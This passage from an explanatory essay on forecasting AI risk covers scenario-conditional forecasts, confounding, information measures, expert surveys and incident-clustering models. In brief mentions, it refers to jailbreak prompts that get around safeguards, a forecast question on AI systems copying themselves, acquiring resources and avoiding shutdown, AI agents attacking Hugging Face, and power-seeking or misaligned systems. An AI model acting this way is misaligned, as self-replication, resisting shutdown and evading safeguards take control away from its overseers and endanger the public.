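| Worst case, with unchecked adoption of AI | More than 2,500 |
| Average case, with some regulation | About 1,000 |
| Best case, with strong oversight | Possibly below the 2024 level, after a decline from 2025 |

The researchers made these curves by exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level of a series by giving recent months more weight than older ones. In its simplest form, the equation is

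new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level,

where α is between 0 and 1. Other versions estimate a trend in the same way and extend it into the future. The method uses only past counts, so it contains no information about what regulation does. Cebrian and colleagues give no estimate of how much any particular rule would reduce incidents. The three curves are therefore a high, a middle and a low extrapolation, and the link to supervision is a plausible story added to each.

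The AI Index's figure of 435 incidents for January 2026 is about half the 2024 peak, but it may not be comparable with the projection. The projection covers hazards as well as incidents, and the later figure may leave hazards out. A change in the monitor's news sources or sorting rules could also have lowered the count. We would need figures for both dates, counted the same way, to tell whether the world is closest to the best case, as the lower figure suggests. Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that oversight caused it.

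Supervision can also change how many problems people report. In a separate simulation, Cebrian and colleagues assume that people report less when supervisors ignore their reports. A supervisor who always handles the most serious cases first then gets more reports from experts and fewer from ordinary users. Problems that users notice, such as poor content moderation, become more common again. A count of users' reports could therefore fall while the problems users notice grew.

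One of the researchers' examples does include a dated intervention. In June 2023, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, harder to use. The number of jailbreak prompts in a collection from online communities then fell, while an extrapolation of the earlier trend kept rising. This is better evidence of an effect than the projections to 2030, because a specific change happened at a known time. But it is one case, and some of the fall could have come from users losing interest or sharing their prompts elsewhere.

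### Why the gap between scenarios isn't an effect

A scenario-conditional forecast compares worlds in which AI progress is rapid with worlds in which it is slow. To know what slowing AI down would achieve, we need to compare the same world with and without the slowdown. The two comparisons give different answers if something else affects both the speed of AI progress and the amount of harm.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of an AI race between great powers. A race makes rapid progress more likely, and it also makes every country less careful:

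| | Race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of disaster if progress is rapid | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of disaster if progress is slow | 8% | 1% |

Of the worlds with rapid progress, 80% have a race, so the chance of disaster given rapid progress is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% = 8.6%.

Only 20% of the worlds with slow progress have a race, so the chance of disaster given slow progress is

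0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.4%.

The gap is 6.2 percentage points, but rapid progress adds only 2 points to the risk, with or without a race. A government that slowed AI down without ending the race would therefore remove less than a third of the apparent difference. To calculate the effect of rapid progress, the forecaster must keep the chance of a race at 50% in both cases, which gives a risk of 6.5% with rapid progress and 4.5% with slow progress.

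The cybercrime forecasts for 2026 may show this problem. Experts made these forecasts in May and June 2026, and the figures differ by $6 billion depending on how capable AI is assumed to be in 2030. AI's abilities in 2030 can't cause crime in 2026. Faster progress in the second half of 2026 might explain some of the gap, but the rest probably reflects what a rapid scenario would imply about conditions that already exist.

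The catastrophe forecasts suggest a smaller role for common causes. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves about 5% for other catastrophes. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If that share equals the 2% risk from AI, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5%. Experts therefore don't seem to expect worlds with rapid progress to be much more dangerous in other ways. This is only a rough check, because it combines medians from separate questions. It also can't detect a common cause that affects only AI risks, such as careless developers.

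A common cause can also make the gap too small. A strong economy could speed up AI research and pay for better computer security. Cybercrime in the rapid scenario would then be lower than rapid progress alone would make it, so the $24 billion gap in 2031 would understate the effect.

The cause of the slowdown also matters. Research might reach a technical limit, governments might agree on a treaty, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. Any of these could produce the slow scenario, but a treaty might reduce other dangers and a war would add to them. The slow-progress forecast averages over whichever causes the experts had in mind, so it doesn't describe the result of any one policy.

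Forecasting Research Institute researchers say only that their questions help to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. Karger and colleagues are less consistent. In their abstract, they attribute about half of a projected fall in US labour force participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They calculated this from the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios for 2050, in which participation is 59.2% and 55.0%. But they warn in a footnote that this difference is not a cleanly identified effect of AI capabilities.

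### Asking about effects directly

Karger and colleagues used a better design for their questions about government policies. They asked respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt it. The median economist expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point if AI progress was rapid, and a universal basic income to lower it by 2 points.

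The instruction to ignore the conditions matters because a government would be more likely to introduce retraining when many people were losing their jobs. Without it, a forecaster who believes that retraining helps might still predict low participation in a world with the programme.

Researchers can score a forecast of an effect when an experiment has measured that effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested AI forecasts of 3,068 effects from 39 economics papers. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers, and their intervals contained the true result about as often as they should. These results are encouraging for questions about retraining programmes, which governments can try on some people and not others. Nobody can run such an experiment on the worldwide speed of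 AI progress, so forecasts of its effect will be much harder to check.

### Forecasts that can't be scored

At most one of the three scenarios will be the best match in 2030. If it is the moderate one, nobody will know whether cybercrime losses would have been $46 billion with slow progress or $70 billion with rapid progress. The difference between those two forecasts can't be tested whichever scenario occurs, because progress would have to be both slow and rapid.

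This also gives forecasters less reason to work carefully. If they expect to be scored only on the scenario that occurs, and the economists' 14% is right, their forecasts for the rapid scenario have an 86% chance of never being scored. Yet a government would most need good forecasts in that scenario. Accuracy on the scenario that does occur is some evidence of skill, but someone can understand an ordinary economy well and still be wrong about one in which AI does most work.

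Forecasts for a single scenario have the same problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the harm from 24 AI risks, assuming "business as usual". According to MIT FutureTech, which published the results as a heatmap, this means organizations and governments continue their existing practices. If the forecasts persuade governments to act, the assumption no longer holds and less harm may follow. The lower harm would not make the experts' forecasts wrong, but nobody could confirm them.

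### When a scenario already contains the outcome

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a scenario called "Take-Off", in which misaligned systems pose severe risks and many people lose their jobs to AI. Asking how likely severe AI risks or large job losses are in that scenario would be pointless, because its description already includes them. The only open question would be how likely the scenario itself is. Molly therefore rules out conditions whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome.

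Partial overlap between a scenario and the outcome being forecast is harder to notice. In the rapid scenario of the economists' survey, AI surpasses all customer service agents and clerical workers, which comes close to assuming that these jobs disappear. But the scenarios are meant to describe capabilities, not adoption, and employers might keep human staff even if AI could do the work. A respondent who forgets this distinction will partly forecast what the scenario has already assumed.

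### When reality falls between scenarios

By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in research but only the slow one in robotics. A panel might then choose "moderate" as the best overall match. The forecast for rapid progress would probably be more relevant to cybercrime, because criminals need good software far more than good robots. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually imagined this combination of fast progress in mental tasks and slow progress in robotics.

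The outer scenarios also cover outcomes beyond their descriptions. Respondents who expect AI to stop improving have to choose "slow", and those who expect progress far beyond the rapid scenario have to choose "rapid". Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which could lead respondents to expect too much. One of LEAP's researchers replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario.

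In software, events have supported those respondents' view. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take humans about three hours. If that task length doubled every four months, the pace that Trout and colleagues report for AI agents, it would have passed eight hours by about the end of October. The slow scenario requires AI to complete only half of eight-hour programming tasks. For software, that scenario therefore now implies almost no further progress until 2030, and the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is wider than their names suggest.

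More scenarios would fit reality better, but three levels of progress each for software, research and robotics would already make 27 combinations. Few experts would give careful forecasts for all of them. A survey can instead describe only the abilities that matter most for the outcome, such as how well AI finds security flaws if the question is about cybercrime.

### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

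Climate scientists have argued since 2000 about whether scenarios need probabilities. That year, the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely each was. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is, and will make up their own if experts don't supply them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, and that the kind of probabilities used in the natural sciences don't suit such choices. They thought a scenario should explore what would follow from those choices.

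Later experience partly supported Schneider's side. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that many studies had presented a very high-emission scenario as "business as usual" although it had become increasingly unlikely. Readers had treated a scenario with no stated probability as a prediction. But the other side's point applies strongly to AI, because a government that reads about a dangerous scenario may act to prevent it and so change its probability.

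AI researchers have taken both approaches. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, while the Centre for Future Generations presents five scenarios to inform decisions under deep uncertainty "rather than predicting a single outcome". Scenarios alone are enough when one policy works well in all of them. When the best policy depends on the scenario, choosing one implies a view about how likely each scenario is, even if nobody states it.

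Suppose that a security programme would cost $5 billion and prevent 10% of the cybercrime losses reported in 2031. It would lose $0.4 billion if progress was slow and gain $2 billion if it was rapid. If those were the only two scenarios, the programme would be worthwhile when the chance of rapid progress was above

0.4 / (0.4 + 2.0) = 17%.

The economists' average of 14% is below the 17% threshold and would count against the programme, while the public's average of 18% would count in its favour. An analyst who doesn't want to assign probabilities to scenarios can still publish the threshold. Policymakers then only have to decide whether rapid progress is more or less likely than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

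## How much do the recast questions say about the original event?

Answering a recast question usually removes only a little of the uncertainty about the original event. When researchers tested possible indicators of extinction from AI, no indicator due by 2030 removed more than about 4% of forecasters' uncertainty on average. Aggregates also leave out which company or country an event involves, the order in which events happen, and whether one event changes the rate of later ones.

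### Measuring the information in an answer

Let E be the event that people care about and Q the recast question. If E has probability p, a standard measure of the uncertainty about it is its entropy,

H(E) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. If H(E|Q) is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster knows the answer to Q, the information that Q provides about E is

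I(E;Q) = H(E) − H(E|Q).

The remaining uncertainty, H(E|Q), is what the forecaster loses by answering Q instead of E. Suppose that E has a 10% chance and Q a 20% chance, and that E is 30% likely if Q is true and 5% likely if it is false:

| | Probability of this answer | Chance of E | Uncertainty about E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 10% | 0.469 bits |
| Q is true | 20% | 30% | 0.881 bits |
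| Q is false | 80% | 5% | 0.286 bits |

The average uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits. The answer to Q therefore removes only 0.064 bits, about 14% of the original uncertainty, even though E is six times as likely when Q is true as when it is false. A "yes" leaves the forecaster less certain than before, because it raises the probability of E from 10% to 30%, which is closer to an even chance.

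Errors in the record reduce the information further. If a database's answer to Q is wrong 10% of the time, the share of uncertainty removed falls from 14% to 8%. Counts based on press reports can lose much more. For driverless cars, they barely track official counts.

The same measure shows which recast questions matter for the running example. Suppose one AI incident in 20,000 is large enough, and a forecaster thinks 400 and 800 incidents a year are equally likely. Learning the true number would move the probability that such an event happens by 2050 from 50% to either 38% or 62%, which removes only 4% of the uncertainty. If the forecaster instead knows there are 400 incidents a year, but can't tell whether one in 20,000 or one in 2,000 is large enough, learning the true share would remove 43% of the uncertainty.

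### Which questions are most informative about extinction?

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the questions whose answers would most change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events, usually for three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. A team of question writers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

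Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. After this screening, the researchers tested 13 of the questions by asking the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts answered random selections from most of the same questions.

For each question, a forecaster gave the probability of the indicator and the probability of extinction if the indicator came true. The probability of extinction if it did not come true follows from these two numbers and the forecaster's overall estimate. The researchers then calculated the share of uncertainty that the answer would remove, as in the 14% example:

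| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response barely reduces the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
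| Specialists think an extinction-level virus will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, but safety is difficult and gets little political attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters started with an average extinction probability of 0.25% and mostly learned from concrete harms. The experts started at 17% and learned more from whether developers had made AI safe. The experts also found questions due between 2040 and 2070 far more informative (5.9% on average) than those due by 2030 (0.6%).

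These averages can depend on a single person. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance to the 2030 event in which AI cuts people off from money or voting, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that forecaster, the question removes 25% of the uncertainty. For the other seven, it removes about 0.5% on average. With so few respondents, chance could explain all the differences between individual questions in the table.

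There is better evidence that the interviews produced more useful questions than forecasting sites do. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 40. The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the researchers screened their own questions partly for informativeness but chose the others for popularity. The most informative popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, removed 0.3% of the uncertainty.

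Several indicators together can be more informative than any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about every combination of four leading questions. If all four bad outcomes happened, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times their starting estimate. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that estimate. But the starting estimate had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the main survey, mostly because two superforecasters changed their minds. Most single indicators would cause a smaller change than that, so the answers are not precise measurements of stable beliefs.

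### Can an early answer settle the disagreement?

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the two groups discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

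Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. The participants then searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired each concerned participant with each sceptic, and expected the answer to narrow the median pair's gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

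The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The sceptics' figure looks low after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though such an attack is not the same as an evaluator finding all the abilities the question lists.

Some familiar aggregates were useless as indicators. Learning whether US economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030 removed none of the median participant's uncertainty in either group. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070, which removed 8.9% of their uncertainty but only 0.02% of the sceptics'. An aggregate can therefore be informative to the concerned group if it takes an extreme value that only very powerful AI could explain.

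The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This is reasonable, since a shift among careful forecasters would suggest new evidence had appeared, but the question doesn't help anyone decide what evidence to look for.

### Poor questions or a real limit?

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a large disagreement is unlikely to depend on any single question, because if it did, people would already disagree less. That is plausible but not necessarily true. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By the end of 2030, they would almost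 completely agree.

Alice and Bob can settle their dispute so quickly only because they disagree about what will happen by 2030. People with consistent beliefs expect that learning the answer to a question will, on average, leave their own estimate unchanged. If both sides give Q the same probability, and the concerned side's estimate remains higher whatever the answer, the expected gap in percentage points doesn't shrink. A question can close the gap only if the two sides expect different answers and would change their minds a lot.

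The real participants disagreed mostly about later events. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median probabilities of 88% and 90%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. The 5% figure therefore probably reflects a real limit on what events before 2030 can settle.

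The limit is less severe for one person's uncertainty than for a disagreement between two people. The best question removed 5.3% of the uncertainty for the median concerned forecaster and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Better questions might raise these figures. Clearer wording would also help, because two people can imagine very different events behind the same "yes". If the question is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a concerned forecaster may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic pictures a minor laboratory result that technically meets the criteria.

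### New evidence from prediction markets

Neither study can yet check its answers against events. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 293 questions that the prediction market Polymarket had already settled. For each question, an AI model was given up to ten earlier news articles and proposed an indicator question that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. A second model then worked out the indicator's answer and when it became known.

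The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after that moment. If the price moved from p to p′, the indicator's score was

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

Averaged over many questions, this score equals the mutual information I(E;Q) if prices are unbiased and the answer to the indicator caused the price changes. Using market prices removes the need to ask people how much they would change their minds.

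| | Average score | Equivalent to a price move from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits | 57% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 bits | 55% |
| The most informative moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits | 71% |

Only three of the eight models, all among the most capable, scored significantly higher than a random moment would. Even for the best model, a random moment would give over 40% of the score. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models would probably do better than these, which date from early 2026 or before.

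The gap between 0.016 and 0.129 bits shows that market prices often reflect much more new information over a month than a model's question captures. Better questions could close part of that gap. Another part comes from surprises and random price movements, which nobody could have written a question about beforehand.

Wording also affects how informative a recast question is about the original event. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Polymarket asked whether any of them would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's question required an arrest and formal charges. The arrest of two suspects on 25 October moved the market, and the first indicator scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, so the second scored only 0.002 bits.

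Dai and colleagues also gave the settled indicators to other AI models that were forecasting the original questions. Knowing the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's indicators cut these models' mean squared error by about 11%, from 0.198 to 0.176. This supports using indicators for questions that will be settled within months. It is weaker evidence for using them to forecast extinction by 2100, because traders have no comparable series of events to learn from.

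### Which company, and when?

Some of the missing information is about details that an aggregate never includes. Suppose that exactly one of eight AI companies will have a major accident next year, and each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying the company takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and a perfect forecast of the total number of accidents provides none of them. An investor in one of the companies would learn only that it has a 12.5% chance of having the accident.

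Which company was involved can also affect what happens next. Uber halted all its driverless operations after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise left the Californian market after its accident in October 2023. Each event sharply reduced the company's later exposure. A forecaster who extrapolated Cruise's mileage from the summer of 2023 would have expected many more crashes in California than the company could have had.

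The same forecaster might have done better with the industry as a whole, because total driverless mileage in the US grew rapidly between 2024 and 2025. That total doesn't show that Cruise had dropped out while Waymo was expanding. Someone who wanted to know whether driverless cars would spread could ignore that change, but it mattered to Cruise's employees.

The timing of an accident matters for the same reason. Imagine a company that plans to drive 10 million miles a year for five years but would stop after one serious accident. If the accident comes at the end of the first year, the company will have driven 10 million miles. If it comes at the end of the fifth, the company will have driven 50 million. There is one accident in either case, but the measured rate per mile is five times higher in the first. When a company has just stopped because of an accident, its measured rate will often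 be higher than its true rate, because after an unlucky early accident it doesn't go on to drive the safe miles that would bring the rate down.

### When one event leads to more

A Poisson process assumes that one event doesn't affect the chance of the next. In a self-exciting model, each event temporarily raises the rate of later events, as an earthquake does when it sets off aftershocks. The rate at time t is

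λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past events, and g is the extra rate that each event adds, which fades with time. The total area under g is n, the average number of further events that each event triggers directly.

If n is 0.5, each background event triggers 0.5 others on average, these trigger 0.25 more, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 2, so the long-run rate is twice the background rate. In general it is

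μ / (1 − n), for n below 1.

If n is 1 or more, the process has no stable long-run rate. Events then multiply until something outside the model stops them, such as a new law or a lack of targets.

For AI, criminals might copy a fraud that they read about, or one user might publish a method of getting around a model's safeguards that thousands of others then try. Such triggering changes the chance of at least one event even when the average rate stays the same. The table assumes an average of one large event per decade, with any triggered events following soon after the first:

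| Events triggered by each event, n | Background events per decade | Chance of at least one event in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson process) | 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 18% |

With n at 0.8, most decades have no event and a few have many. A forecaster who correctly predicted the average but assumed a Poisson process would give the first event more than three times its true probability. A forecaster who instead treated the background rate as the total rate would get that probability right but underestimate the number of events fivefold.

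Triggering also makes prevention more valuable. If n is 0.5, a safeguard that stops one background event prevents two events on average. Triggering also makes the yearly count less predictable, because the standard deviation over long periods is 1/(1 − n) times that of a Poisson process with the same mean. With a mean of 400 incidents and n at 0.5, the standard deviation is 40 instead of 20.

Incidents can cluster in the data without one triggering another. In a model fitted to dates of discovery, the attack on Hugging Face would appear to have triggered earlier incidents that developers found only afterwards. Two incidents with the same cause, such as a faulty update, would also cluster even if neither led to the other.

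### When an event leads to safeguards

Accidents can also lower the rate of later ones, because companies fix faults and governments pass laws. Suppose large events initially occur at a rate of 0.2 a year and the response to each one halves the rate. The expected number over 20 years is then about two, compared with four if nobody responded. The count also varies less than a Poisson count with the same mean, because a run of early events brings the rate down.

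The chance of the first event is 98% with or without these responses. Safeguards can prevent the first disaster only if people adopt them after smaller incidents or near misses. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey argued that warning events would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

If they are right, the risk of a large incident could even fall as small incidents become more common. Suppose the number of incidents doubles, and the resulting safeguards cut the share that become disasters by 60%. The rate of disasters is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its old level. Multiplying the new count by the old share would instead give twice the old rate.

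Experts disagree even about the direction of this effect. In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction would be almost twice as likely if AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or other essentials by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might reduce the risk by making people take the danger more seriously. The institute replied that only a few experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of event to cause a strong reaction.

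The concerned group in the earlier collaboration gave conflicting answers about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused events with large and rising death tolls. In two questions, the group's median risk of existential catastrophe was 23% if the events didn't happen. If they did happen, it was 17% in one question and 37% in the other. The 17% figure suggests that the events would bring effective safeguards, and the 37% figure suggests that they would mainly reveal how dangerous AI had become.

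As with conditional forecasts of aggregates, these figures don't isolate the effect of the event. A deadly accident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may cause people to make AI safer. A forecaster could separate the two by asking how much the risk would change if the same accident happened but governments and companies did nothing in response. The difference between that answer and the ordinary conditional forecast would be an estimate of how much the response reduces the risk.
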